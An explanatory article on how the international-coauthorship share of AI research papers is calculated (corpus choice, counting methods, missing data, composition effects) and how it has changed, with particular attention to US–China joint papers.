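# The share of AI research papers with international coauthors, and how it has changed

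## How the share of international AI papers is calculated

The international share of AI research is the percentage of AI papers whose authors list institutions in at least two countries. It can be calculated for the whole world or for one country. It depends on where authors work, not on their nationality, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a colleague at MIT counts as domestic. Governments watch the figure because it bears on how far a country relies on others. Boothby and Schneider, in *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, a brief from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), note that countries tend to collaborate abroad less in fields where they have sufficient resources at home. A low share can therefore be a sign of strength, or of a wish to keep expertise within the country. Daniel Hook, who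 runs the research-data company Digital Science, thinks governments now use AI as "a strategic asset, akin to energy or military capability", Ellis (2025) reports in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. Forecasters treat the location of research as a clue to future economic and military power, which is why the forecasting group Epoch codes landmark AI papers by country, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Forecasters also look to joint US–China papers for signs of decoupling, the separation of the two countries' research systems.

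Calculating the share takes a single division. Published figures differ mostly because analysts make different choices before dividing: which collection of records to use, which papers count as AI, how to assign countries to each paper, how to credit those countries, what to divide by, and which recent years to leave out.

### Picking out the AI papers

A corpus is the collection of publication records from which the analyst picks the AI papers. Some corpora are selective. The publisher Elsevier admits journals and conference proceedings to its Scopus database on the advice of subject experts, and NCSES filters the records again before using them. OpenAlex, a free catalogue, includes far more. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, it adds records from the agencies that register articles and from university and national repositories to those it inherited from a discontinued Microsoft database.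 The choice of corpus affects the international share as well as the total number of papers, because an article in a local-language journal is presumably less likely to have a foreign coauthor than a paper at a large machine-learning conference.

AI has no natural boundary as a field, and the simplest way to draw one is by subject code. Boothby and Schneider use Elsevier's All Science Journal Classification, which labels journals and proceedings, along with an algorithm that classifies papers from multidisciplinary journals. A rule like this probably excludes a paper on a neural network for reading X-rays if it appears in a radiology journal, and it includes a paper only marginally about AI if its journal is labeled as AI.

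Researchers can instead identify AI papers by keyword. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which supplied the publication data for the 2023 AI Index, used a list of Chinese AI terms to find Chinese-language papers.

CSET identifies English-language AI papers with a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples. *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, from CSET's public data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains the procedure. Authors who post to the preprint server arXiv tag their papers by subject, and editors correct the tags. ETO trained separate models on the titles and abstracts of those papers, for AI in general and for computer vision, language processing and robotics. It then ran the models on all other articles since 2010 with an English title or abstract, and also tagged as AI any article that one of the narrower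 models identified. The method identifies AI papers in medicine or agriculture as readily as in computer science. ETO warns that subjects such as AI have unclear boundaries and that readers should treat the results as estimates.

Studies also use different classifiers to identify AI papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) applies the CSO Classifier to papers in OpenAlex. The classifier compares each paper's title and abstract with a map of 15,000 computing topics, looking first for exact matches and then for related wording, and then discards outliers. The resulting count covers only AI within computer science.

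### Countries, credit and the denominator

A paper's countries are those of the institutions its authors list on it. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* gives the example of a Jane Smith at the University of Texas. The papers she writes there still count as American after she moves to Tokyo, and the papers she writes in Tokyo count as Japanese even if she grew up in Chicago. A paper counts once for each country with at least one author, however many authors that country has.

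ETO uses "country" for any territory with its own code in the international standard list, and notes that such territories may or may not appear separately from the state they belong to. Hong Kong has its own code, and Stanford HAI lists it separately from China in its 2026 ranking of highly cited papers. An analyst who does the same counts every paper coauthored between Hong Kong and neighbouring Shenzhen as international.

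Suppose the world produces five AI papers in a year. Paper A has authors in the US only, B in the US and the UK, C in the US, the UK and China, D in China only, and E in the US and China. Three of the five (B, C and E) are international, so the world share is 3/5. The US appears on four papers, three of them international, so its share is 3/4. China's share is 2/3 and the UK's is 2/2.

Those national figures use whole counting, in which a paper counts as one full paper for every country on it. Fractional counting splits each paper equally among its countries, so each country on paper C gets a third of a paper. The US then has 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 2⅓ papers, of which 1⅓ are international.

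| | Papers (whole) | International (whole) | Share, whole counting | Share, fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5 | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| United States | 4 | 3 | 75% | 57% |
| China | 3 | 2 | 67% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Under whole counting every country is above the world figure. This looks like a mistake, since an average ought to lie somewhere among its parts. It happens because whole counting enters an international paper once for each of its countries and a domestic paper only once. The three national totals add up to nine papers, not five, and seven of the nine are international. More generally, if the world has D domestic papers and I international ones, with an average of m countries on each international paper, then

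world share = I / (D + I)

pooled national share = mI / (D + mI)

and the pooled national share is always the larger, because m is at least two. With a world share of 20% and exactly two countries on each international paper, it is already 33%. A big country with mostly domestic papers can still fall below the world figure, but the average of all countries, weighted by their papers, cannot. Anyone who estimates the world share by averaging national rates will therefore get too high a number. Fractional counting removes the effect: the credits in the example add up to five, and the national shares, weighted by credit, average exactly 60%.

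Whole counting is suited to measuring how often a country's researchers work with people abroad, and fractional counting to measuring how much each country produced. NCSES uses whole counting for Boothby and Schneider's AI collaboration rates and fractional counting for countries' total output in *S&E publications, by selected country* (2026). Epoch has a variant of fractional counting that divides credit for a paper among its authors instead of countries, so a paper by nine Americans and one Briton counts as nine tenths American.

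A joint paper has at least one author institution in each of two named countries. ETO's *Documentation* for its Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics counts a paper once for each pair of countries on it. Papers B and E make one pair each, but C makes three (US–UK, US–China and UK–China), so three international papers yield five country pairs. A paper with n countries yields n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a paper from ten countries yields 45. The counts in a table of pairs therefore can't be added up to get the number of international papers.

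The share also depends on the denominator. Papers C and E, the two joint US–China papers, are 2/5 of the world's papers, 2/4 of America's, 2/3 of China's and 2/3 of all international papers. A percentage for "US–China collaboration" given without its denominator could correctly be any of these. The analyst also has to drop the latest years because their records are still incomplete.

### What the main databases hold

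CSET builds its corpus by merging other corpora, and its sources change over time. For the 2023 AI Index, it combined Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, arXiv, the machine-learning site Papers with Code, and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese database. By the time of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), CSET had added OpenAlex, The Lens and Semantic Scholar, dropped Dimensions and CNKI, and replaced its classifier. ETO's current list of sources no longer includes Web of Science, although ETO's *Country Activity Tracker*, the public dashboard for these data, still credited it in December 2025. ETO's *Documentation* for the dashboard records a major data update in October 2025, after further changes to the corpus.

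The US government's statistics use a version of Scopus that contains literature with English titles and abstracts, according to NCSES's *Technical Appendix* (2025). Science-Metrix's *Bibliometrics indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2025) says the official indicators include the social sciences but leave out the arts and humanities. Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence* used Dimensions, Digital Science's database, and defined AI by the Fields of Research classification, a general scheme of academic subjects. OpenAlex users have a choice of definitions, because ETO has a file of its own subject labels for OpenAlex works, updated monthly, according to the *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay.

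| Corpus | What it includes | How analysts define AI in it | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET and ETO | Over 280 million articles from OpenAlex, The Lens, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and Papers with Code, preprints among them | Classifier that learned from arXiv subject tags; all disciplines, 2010 onward | Needs an English title or abstract; lacks many Chinese journals; some papers have no author or country |
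| Scopus (Elsevier) | Journals and proceedings that experts select | Journal subject codes, plus an algorithm for multidisciplinary journals | No preprints in the NCSES version; probably misses applied AI in other fields' journals; some incomplete addresses |
| Web of Science (Clarivate) | Selected journals and proceedings | Usually a journal subject category for AI; CSET ran its own classifier | Selective, and thin outside English |
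| Dimensions (Digital Science) | Publications with links to grants, patents, clinical trials and policy documents | Fields of Research codes | AI total far below the others, probably from a narrow definition |
| OpenAlex | Free catalogue of registered and deposited works | CSO Classifier (AI Index) or ETO's labels | Large and growing share of papers with no known country; some affiliations are guesses |

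Counts of AI publications differ widely between datasets. Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index, which used CSET's data, gave 496,010 AI publications for 2021. The 2024 edition gave 242,290 for 2022 and described this as a rise of 1.1%, which implies about 240,000 for 2021, less than half the earlier figure. A footnote in the 2024 edition describes the new numbers as differing "slightly" from the old. The mix of publication types also changed. Between the two editions, the 2021 count fell by about a quarter for journal articles and by almost two thirds for conference papers, from 85,094 to 31,629. Preprints went from 65,210 for 2021 in the old data to 5,070 for 2022 in the new. If international coauthorship is more common in some of these types than in others, the switch in data will have changed the international share even if researchers collaborated just as they had before.

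Boothby and Schneider counted 123,402 AI articles in Scopus for 2022. For 2024, Stanford HAI found about 258,000 in OpenAlex, while Ellis gives about 60,000 from Dimensions. Digital Science calls Dimensions the world's largest database of its kind, so a shortage of records is unlikely to explain Ellis's low total.

Mixing these numbers can give badly wrong results. Of the 123,402 Scopus articles, 12,642 had an American author, and 39% of those were international, which implies about 4,900 international papers for the US with all its partners. CSET counted more than twice as many, 10,470, with China alone in 2021. The gap comes from differences in the corpora and the definitions of AI, since the one-year difference in dates is far too small to explain it. An analyst who divided CSET's joint papers by the 12,642 American articles in Scopus would get the absurd result that 83% of American AI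 papers had a Chinese coauthor. Most mixtures produce errors that are harder to notice and therefore get published.

### Errors to look for

Missing addresses are probably the most serious problem at present. In Stanford HAI's OpenAlex data, the proportion of AI publications with no known country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI thinks likely reflects changes in the metadata. If a quarter of the papers with known countries are international every year, keeping the unknown papers in the denominator gives a share of 22.5% when a tenth of papers lack a country and about 15% when 39.3% do. The share would seem to fall sharply even though collaboration had not changed. ETO cautions that papers without this information stay in the overall totals of its Research Almanac but may drop out of the country figures, so dividing one by the other can produce this error. The unknown papers should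 be left out of the denominator and their number reported.

Even this does not fix partial gaps. A US–China paper with its Chinese address missing is counted as a domestic American one. Boothby and Schneider exclude articles with incomplete addresses, since nobody can reliably tell whether they are international. This is cautious, but it may disproportionately remove international papers, which tend to have more authors and therefore more addresses that could be missing. OpenAlex sometimes infers a missing affiliation from the author's most recent publications, which could assign the wrong country to someone who has just moved. ETO reports that 21% of the articles in its corpus have no author data and that 28% of the distinct organisations have no country, though these figures cover every field, and AI papers may have fewer gaps.

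An author with two affiliations causes the opposite problem, because a paper can count as international even if no researchers from different countries worked together. Stanford HAI's 2026 method credits every country where an author has an affiliation. If a researcher with posts in Beijing and Toronto writes a paper alone, it counts for both China and Canada, and a program that looks for two countries on a paper will classify it as international. Boothby and Schneider class any solo-authored article as the work of a single institution, while Epoch credits half of the author to each affiliation. Boothby and Schneider also mention honorary affiliations, where the second institution may have had little to do with the research. A rise in double appointments would therefore increase the international share even if researchers formed no new foreign partnerships.

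Missing Chinese-language papers mainly distort China's figure. ETO says that earlier versions of its corpus covered China-based journals better, but that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to the sources. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes the CSET series, warns that the classifier also misses research published only in other languages. The missing papers are presumably mostly domestic. If a corpus holds 100 Chinese papers, 20 of them international, and misses 50 domestic ones, China's share appears to be 20% instead of 13%. The omission also raises the world share, though by less, and hardly changes the American share.

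Indexing lag is the delay before a year's papers are fully on record, and it makes the latest years look too low. Stanford HAI said in 2023 that a year's publications sometimes take until the middle of the following year to come in, so its 2023 edition stopped at 2021, as the previous edition had. ETO is more cautious and treats the latest two years as possibly incomplete. Its files have a column called "complete", which is false for any year ETO considers materially unfinished, and those years are best left out of the series. The version Our World in Data took in April 2026 ends with 2024.

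Lag can make the count of joint papers too low without changing the international share. If 30% of a year's records are still missing, evenly across all kinds of paper, the count is 30% too low but the share is correct. The share is wrong only when international papers arrive later or earlier than domestic ones, or when addresses arrive later than titles. A drop in the number of joint papers in the last year or two is therefore very weak evidence of a real decline. ETO also keeps adding records for older years, so the whole series should come from one download.

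ETO also leaves out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because errors in matching authors to countries could account for numbers that small. If a pair goes from 30 papers to 26 to 24, the third year is blank, and treating that blank as zero would make a small decline look like the end of the collaboration.

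## How the overall share has changed, worldwide and by country

Over the past two decades, the international share of AI papers has risen in most large research countries. The exceptions are China and India, which now publish the most. The best long series comes from Boothby and Schneider, who used Scopus data to track the six largest producers from 2003 to 2022. The share rose from 24% to 39% in the US, from 36% to 66% in the UK, from 37% to 42% in Germany and from 15% to 28% in Japan. China's share rose from 7% in 2009 to 23% in 2015, then fell to 16% in 2022. India's share fluctuated without an upward trend and averaged 10% in 2017–22, the lowest of the six.

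Boothby and Schneider also separated papers written within a single institution from collaborations between institutions in the same country. In the US, single-institution papers fell from 48% to 31% of the total while domestic collaborations stayed between 25% and 30%, so nearly all of the shift was to international collaboration. China's single-institution papers fell even more, from 59% to 38%, but most of the shift there was to domestic collaboration, which made up 41% of China's AI papers in 2017–22, the highest proportion of the six countries.

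Larger teams probably explain part of the rise elsewhere. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) found that the average AI paper in a set of established journals and conferences had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021. If each coauthor independently has a 10% chance of working abroad, a two-author paper has a 10% chance of being international and a four-author paper has a 27% chance. The share can therefore rise a lot without researchers becoming more inclined to work with people abroad.

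### AI compared with the rest of science

In 2017–22, AI papers in all six countries were less likely to have international coauthors than science and engineering papers in general. The gap was small in the US, where 37% of AI papers had international coauthors, compared with 39% of all papers. Across the six countries, 42% of AI papers came from a single institution, compared with 26% of all papers.

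The official US government series on AI still appears to end in 2022. Two later Indicators reports, prepared by NCSES under the guidance of the National Science Board, extend the rates for all sciences but not the AI rates. *Discovery* (2025) covers years up to 2023, and *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) goes up to 2024. Both use semiconductors as their special case, and *Discovery* refers readers to the earlier work for AI.

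| Country | AI papers, 2017–22 | AI papers, 2022 | All science and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 61% | 66% | 68% (2023) |
| Germany | 40% | 42% | 56% (2023) |
| United States | 37% | 39% | 40% (2022) |
| Japan | 25% | 28% | 32% (2022) |
| China | 17% | 16% | 17% (2022) |
| India | 10% | – | 23% (2022) |

By 2022, AI papers from the US, the UK and China were about as likely to have international coauthors as those countries' papers in the rest of science. The gap was large only for Germany and India. All the figures use Scopus data and whole counting, but NCSES extracted the AI data in 2023 and the all-science data in 2025, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

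Semiconductors are a strategic technology, but American and Chinese researchers still collaborate internationally on them at least as much as in science as a whole. In 2024, 53% of American semiconductor papers had international coauthors, compared with 41% for American science as a whole. In China, the shares were 17% and 16%.

China's share of papers with international coauthors has also fallen across all fields, from a peak of 22% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. The National Science Board notes that China is the only top producer whose share has fallen from its peak in this way. The decline in AI began three years earlier but was about the same size, so an explanation that applies only to AI probably doesn't account for all of it.

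### The worldwide share of AI papers

Worldwide, the share of all science and engineering papers with international coauthors rose from 19% in 2012 to 22% in 2024. None of the main sources (NCSES, Stanford HAI and ETO) publishes a continuous worldwide series for AI papers. Boothby and Schneider write that international collaboration in AI has "gradually increased overall", but they give percentages only for countries.

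According to Zhou and colleagues, the worldwide share of AI papers with international coauthors rose steadily to nearly 50% in 2020. They studied about 497,000 papers from 1990 to 2021, taken from journals in a standard AI category, the AI conferences that the China Computer Federation recommends, and one other leading conference. They excluded workshop papers. Because their figure covers only established venues, the share for AI research in general is almost certainly lower.

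A rough ceiling for AI in general can be worked out from Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2024), in *Rise of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Science*, who searched OpenAlex by keyword for papers from 2017 to 2023. The roughly 958,000 papers in their final sample involved an average of 1.30 countries each. If s is the international share and m the average number of countries on an international paper, then

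1 + s(m − 1) = 1.30, so s = 0.30 / (m − 1)

International papers involve at least two countries each, so their worldwide share cannot be more than about 30%. If they average 2.2 countries, the share is 25%. This estimate is approximate because Ding and colleagues dropped the papers with the longest author lists and most of those with missing institutions, which were a third of their non-generative AI papers. Still, a worldwide share between 20% and 30% seems plausible for those years.

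Ding and colleagues also found that papers on generative AI were about as likely as other AI papers to have international coauthors, so the recent boom in that area is unlikely to have changed the overall share much by itself.

### The fall in machine learning

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking recent decline, which was in machine learning. The study covers 106,622 full-length papers from 13 top conferences between 2000 and mid-2024, takes authors' institutions from OpenAlex, and compares five subfields over five-year periods. In machine learning, defined as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the share of papers with international coauthors dropped sharply in 2020–24 and ended well below the share in the other subfields. At general AI conferences, the share peaked at 36% in 2015–19. In 2020–24 it was still rising in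 computer vision, at 40%, and in web research and information retrieval, at 38%. In language processing it had grown from 11% at the start of the century to 31%.

Li and colleagues also calculated the proportion of coauthor pairs who work in different countries. A paper with four authors, one of them abroad, has six pairs, three of which cross a border, or 50%. With eight authors and one abroad, the figure is 25%, though both papers count as international under the usual definition. On this measure, most subfields peaked in 2010–14 and have declined since, even where the share of papers with international coauthors kept rising. This would be expected if teams were growing faster than their number of foreign members. Machine learning again had the lowest proportion, at 5% in 2020–24.

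Li and colleagues attribute the fall in machine learning to fewer China–US papers. They first present this as speculation, and later treat their figures on country pairs as support for it. China–US collaborations made up about 8% of machine learning's international collaborations in 2020–24, against 12.4% across the five subfields. That share is relatively low, but they give no country pairs for any earlier period, so the figures can't show that it used to be higher. They also cite the slow growth of China–US papers in Stanford HAI's data, but those data cover AI as a whole and stop in 2021.

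A fall in China–US papers could have contributed to a sharp drop in machine learning's international share, but such a drop almost certainly needs other losses as well. Suppose the share halved, leaving 50 international papers where there were once 100. About four of those 50 would be China–US papers. If the other 46 had held steady, China–US papers must once have made up 54 of the 100. That is more than three times the highest proportion in any of the five subfields today, which is about 15%.

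Missing affiliations seem a more likely explanation for the fall. The proportion of machine learning papers with an author from industry also dropped in the same period, to 11%. Li and colleagues suggest that companies moved their research in-house, but that would lower the proportion only if companies also published less, because the measure includes papers written entirely within a company. Gaps in OpenAlex's records would lower both measures. Li and colleagues' own list of highly cited papers gives no institution for the paper on PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, yet their discussion of OpenAlex's limitations does not mention missing affiliations. They could test this explanation by reporting how many machine learning papers lack an affiliation in each period. Until someone does, the fall is weak evidence of any change in how researchers collaborate.

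### The composition effect

Even with perfect records, the worldwide share can fall while each country's own share stays the same. This happens when countries with lower shares increase their output faster than the others, which is called a composition effect. Assigning each paper to its first author's country makes the effect easier to see, because every paper then counts toward exactly one country and the country totals add up to the worldwide total.

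| | Papers before | International before | Papers after | International after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 20 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Rest of the world | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| World | 300 | 100 (33%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

The worldwide share of papers with international coauthors falls from 33% to 28% between the two periods, although it stays at 20% in China and 40% in the rest of the world. The overall share falls because China, which has the lower rate, goes from producing a third of the world's papers to three fifths. The number of papers with international coauthors still grows by 40%.

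Any real change can be split in the same way. Let w be a country's portion of the world's papers and s its international share, and let a bar stand for the average of the first and last year. Then

change in world share = Σ s̄ · Δw + Σ w̄ · Δs

The first sum is the composition effect, and the second is the effect of countries changing their own rates. In the example, the second sum is zero and the first is 0.20 × 0.267 − 0.40 × 0.267, or −5.3 percentage points, which is the whole decline.

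The size of this effect depends on how fast output has grown in countries with low rates of international coauthorship. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) traces countries' shares of the world's AI papers, using fractional counting and OpenAlex data from the OECD. China's share rose from 17% in 2015 to 21% in 2020, 33% in 2024 and a provisional 36% in 2025. India's rose from 1% in 2000 to 8% in 2015 and almost 10% in 2025. Their combined share grew from a quarter to 46% between 2015 and 2025. India's share is higher in Scopus, where 18% of AI papers in 2022 had an author in India. Using Dimensions, Draux found that India's output rose from under 4,000 papers to more than 17,000 in the decade to 2023.

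If 15% of papers from China and India combined had international coauthors, and 40% of papers from everywhere else, the world share would drop from about 34% in 2015 to 29% in 2025, based on Hung's figures for output. Those rates are close to Boothby and Schneider's averages for 2017–22, and the calculation holds them constant. To keep the world share level, the rest of the world would have to raise its own rate from 40% to about 49%. This calculation combines two databases and doesn't measure the actual share, but an effect of around five points is bigger than the entire rise in the all-science share since 2012. The shift in output toward China and India probably also helps explain why that rise was so modest although almost every large producer's own rate was going up, because the two countries accounted for most of the growth in the world's scientific output after 2014.

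Changes in countries' portions of AI output can also raise the worldwide share. In Hung's data, China's portion fell from 29% in 2010 to 17% in 2015, perhaps partly because of changes in coverage, which would have raised the worldwide share by a percentage point or two. A change in the worldwide figure is therefore best reported alongside separate rates for China, India and the rest of the world.

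### Why large countries have lower shares

The composition effect would occur even if each country's rate stayed the same, but growth also tends to reduce a country's rate. A researcher in a small country often has to look abroad for a specialist, a dataset or a laboratory. As a country's research system grows, more of the suitable partners are at home. If Chinese researchers picked coauthors at random from AI researchers worldwide, 83% of their coauthors would be abroad with China's share of those researchers at 17%, and 71% with its share at 29%.

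Those two percentages are China's portions of AI output in 2015 and 2022, according to Hung. If China's international share had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have gone from 23% to just under 20%, but it fell to 16%. So size alone might account for about half of the fall, and the other half needs another explanation, political or otherwise. This calculation is crude, since it uses output as a stand-in for the number of researchers and again combines two databases.

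Countries that publish more AI papers tend to have lower international shares, but not always. Germany, Japan and the UK each published between 3,700 and 4,700 AI papers in 2022, but their international shares were 42%, 28% and 66%, respectively. India publishes about half as many AI papers as China but has a lower share. Language, funding, migration and geography presumably matter too.

China's share fell, but its researchers also did not necessarily write fewer papers with foreigners. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) counts 274,096 AI papers for China and 133,601 for the US in 2003–22. Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023) reports international shares of 16% and 33% for the same years, probably from the same data. Each country therefore had about 44,000 international papers, but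 China's share was about half as large because it published about twice as many papers in total.

The number of China's international AI papers almost certainly rose after 2015 too, but its domestic papers grew faster. In 2022 China had about 6,800 international papers, or 16% of its 42,524 AI papers. The share in 2015 was 23%, so China would have needed about 29,600 AI papers that year to have as many international ones. If it had kept up at least that pace until 2021, that would leave only about 24,000 papers for all of 2003–14, or 2,000 a year, followed by a sudden fifteenfold jump. That is not believable for a field that had been growing for years. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), which uses a separate corpus that runs to 2021, likewise finds that China's international AI papers have grown numerous enough to challenge the lead of the US and the European Union.

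## How to read counts of joint papers, above all between the US and China

The number of joint US–China papers gets more attention than any other figure on international collaboration in AI, and in 2022 it appeared to have fallen. Stanford HAI's 2022 AI Index counted 9,660 such papers for 2021. Feng (2022), in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, compared this with more than 10,000 in 2020 and pointed to rising tensions between the two countries. Tech Monitor called it the first fall since at least 2010 and said it was probably caused by the China Initiative, a US government programme against research espionage.

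Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the AI Index's steering committee, was more careful. In Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), he said it was unclear whether the dip came from late data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change. There was already some reason to suspect the data, because joint papers had also declined slightly between most other pairs of countries, including those among the US, Canada and European countries. A dispute between Washington and Beijing doesn't explain that wider decline very well, whereas the pandemic might and incomplete records would.

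Stanford HAI's 2022 edition had shown a peak in 2019 and a decline afterwards, but both disappeared in the 2023 edition. It counted 10,470 joint papers for 2021, 2.1% more than in 2020, though this was still the slowest growth in any year since 2010.

### Why the figure changed

By the 2023 edition, records for 2021 had had another year to come in, and CSET had added Chinese-language papers. The number of joint papers for 2021 was 8% higher than in the earlier edition, while the number for 2020 was at most 2.5% higher, at about 10,250, as implied by the 2.1% growth from 2020 to 2021. Adding Chinese-language papers should have raised both years by similar proportions, whereas late records mostly raise the latest year. The US–UK figure for 2021 rose by 13%, from 3,560 to 4,040, and hardly any of those papers can have been in Chinese. Indexing lag was therefore probably the main reason for the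 apparent decline.

The change in coverage seems to have affected the early years more. Stanford HAI reported in 2022 that joint US–China papers had increased fivefold since 2010, but in 2023 it put the increase at roughly fourfold. That implies the 2010 count rose from about 1,900 to about 2,600, which is too much to be explained by records arriving more than a decade late.

The change in coverage between the 2022 and 2023 editions raised China's total of AI journal articles far more than it raised the number of joint papers. For 2021, China had 27.5% of 172,000 articles in the 2022 edition, or about 47,000, and 39.8% of 293,480 in the 2023 edition, or about 117,000. The ratio of joint papers to China's journal articles therefore fell by more than half between the two editions, even though the number of joint papers rose.

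The Emerging Technology Observatory found in its Country Activity Tracker that joint US–China AI papers rose by about 3% in 2021. The tracker also relies on CSET's corpus, so this is not independent confirmation. The Observatory compared the rise with a report by Japanese government analysts, who used Clarivate's data and found that joint US–China papers in all fields fell by 5% that year, while international papers in general rose by 7%. AI may have been an exception, or the two databases may simply differ, as the Observatory acknowledges. Finding out would require comparing AI with other fields within a single database.

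Stanford HAI seems to have stopped publishing the series, since the contents of the research chapter in its 2026 report do not list it. The AI Index figures therefore cannot resolve disputes about years after 2021.

### The same papers as a share of each country's output

Stanford HAI's 2023 edition also gave figures for other large pairs of countries. The percentages below are those figures divided by the 496,010 AI publications it counted worldwide for 2021.

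| Pair | Joint AI papers, 2021 | Share of the world's AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| US–China | 10,470 | 2.1% |
| UK–China | 4,130 | 0.8% |
| US–UK | 4,040 | 0.8% |
| US–Germany | 3,420 | 0.7% |
| China–Australia | 2,800 | 0.6% |
| US–Australia | 2,610 | 0.5% |
| US–France | 1,830 | 0.4% |

Every pair in the table includes the US or China. The National Science Board found the same pattern in Scopus for 2003–22, where the highest-ranked pair without either country was the UK and Germany, in 11th place with 2,166 papers. The Board suggests the reason may be how much the US and China publish. Two countries with many researchers will produce many joint papers even if those researchers have no particular preference for each other, so a high position in such a table is not evidence of a close relationship.

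The same joint papers are a larger share of output for the country that publishes less. If China publishes 2.5 times as many AI papers as the US, US-China papers are 2.5 times as large a share of US output as of Chinese output.

Ellis, writing for Digital Science, reports that China has become the top AI collaborator of the US, the UK and the EU, "while needing less reciprocal collaboration than any of them". According to the same Dimensions data, China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the other three combined, so its joint papers with each of them must be a smaller share of its output than of theirs. "Needing" is an interpretation. The share doesn't measure how much Chinese researchers would lose if the collaborations stopped, because that depends on what the foreign partners contribute.

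Digital Science also treats the EU as a single partner in its ranking, so a paper by authors in France and Germany is internal to the EU, although it would be international in a count by country. No member state can therefore be the EU's top partner, though one may well be another member's top partner.

The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 459,932 English-language AI articles for China in 2019–24 and 261,681 for the US, so papers written jointly by the two countries make up about 1.8 times as large a share of the US total as of China's. This ratio depends on the corpus, and in the Scopus data for 2022 it was 3.4.

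The two shares can also move differently over time. According to the Observatory, China's annual output grew by 119% between 2019 and 2024 and American output by 35%. If joint papers had also grown by 35%, they would have stayed the same share of American output but fallen by 38% as a share of Chinese output. A news report could therefore accurately describe US–China collaboration as steady or as down by more than a third, depending on which country's output it used.

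### Using the newer ETO data

ETO's data run later than the AI Index series but are easy to misuse. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) used them to report that researchers in the two countries had written more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. It concluded that research partnerships "continue to thrive". A ten-year total can't really show this. If the two countries had written 4,600 joint papers a year for eight years and then half as many in each of the last two, the total would be only 10% lower than if the pace had held, and they would probably still be the top pair.

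The total is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 AI Index, whose figures for 2020 and 2021 add up to about 20,700. If joint papers had stayed at that level through 2024, the total for 2020 to 2024 would be about 52,000, more than The National gives for the whole decade. The most likely explanation is the change in CSET's data that also roughly halved the world total between the 2023 and 2024 editions of the AI Index. ETO records a major update to the tracker in November 2023, between the two sets of figures. Comparing the 10,470 papers reported for 2021 with the average of 4,600 a year in the later figures would therefore wrongly suggest that collaboration had collapsed.

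The 46,000 papers still allow a rough estimate of the two shares. Because AI research was growing, at least half of them probably date from 2019 or later. If so, between 23,000 and 46,000 joint papers appeared in 2019–24, or about 9–18% of American AI papers and 5–10% of Chinese ones. These estimates combine figures from different versions of ETO's data, so they show only the rough size of the shares, not their trend.

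Measuring a trend requires yearly figures. ETO publishes joint papers in one file and each country's total in another. Dividing the US–China figure for AI by each country's total gives the two shares for that year. Both files should come from the same release, and the country names should be checked. AI Supremacy Index's *Data Processing*, the documentation for a ranking built on ETO's files, notes that the file of national totals uses "China (mainland)" where the file of pairs uses "China". If only one of these included Hong Kong, the share would be wrong.

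The same project shows how a total can become too large. It gives 197,000 joint US–China articles, over four times The National's figure. It combined eight files, one for AI as a whole and others for fields such as computer vision, language processing and robotics, apparently by adding up their counts. A paper on computer vision would then count at least twice. The files on cybersecurity and chip design would also bring in papers unrelated to AI.

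AI Supremacy Index found that ETO marked the pair data as complete up to 2023. Our World in Data's October 2025 version of ETO's national totals covered 2015–2023 and described the papers as English- and Chinese-language. The April 2026 version that replaced it covers 2016–2024 and includes only papers with an English title or abstract. Adding the old 2015 figure to the new series could create a trend that reflects only this change in coverage.

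### China's neighbours

Emerging Technology Observatory's *Singapore's no exception* compares joint AI papers with China and with the US for Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Taiwan between 2016 and 2021. In all five, papers with China grew faster, often by a wide margin. In 2016, only Singapore had more joint papers with China than with the US. By 2021, Australia and Japan did too, but South Korea and Taiwan still had more with the US. The 2023 AI Index figures for Australia, 2,800 papers with China and 2,610 with the US, fit this, though both sets of figures come from CSET.

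These countries' joint papers with the US and with China were both increasing, so faster growth in papers with China does not necessarily mean that they were turning away from the US. A country whose output is growing quickly also tends to appear on more of other countries' papers. The comparison stops in 2021, so it can't show whether later restrictions on research with China had any effect.

### When did the US and China begin to separate?

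Even researchers who agree that a split occurred disagree about when it began. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications in Web of Science from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases. Western countries dominated the network until 2009, and China became a second pole in 2010–16. Collaboration peaked in 2017–21 despite political strain. They call the final phase, 2022–25, "strategic bifurcation". They attribute the pattern partly to government intervention and industrial strategy.

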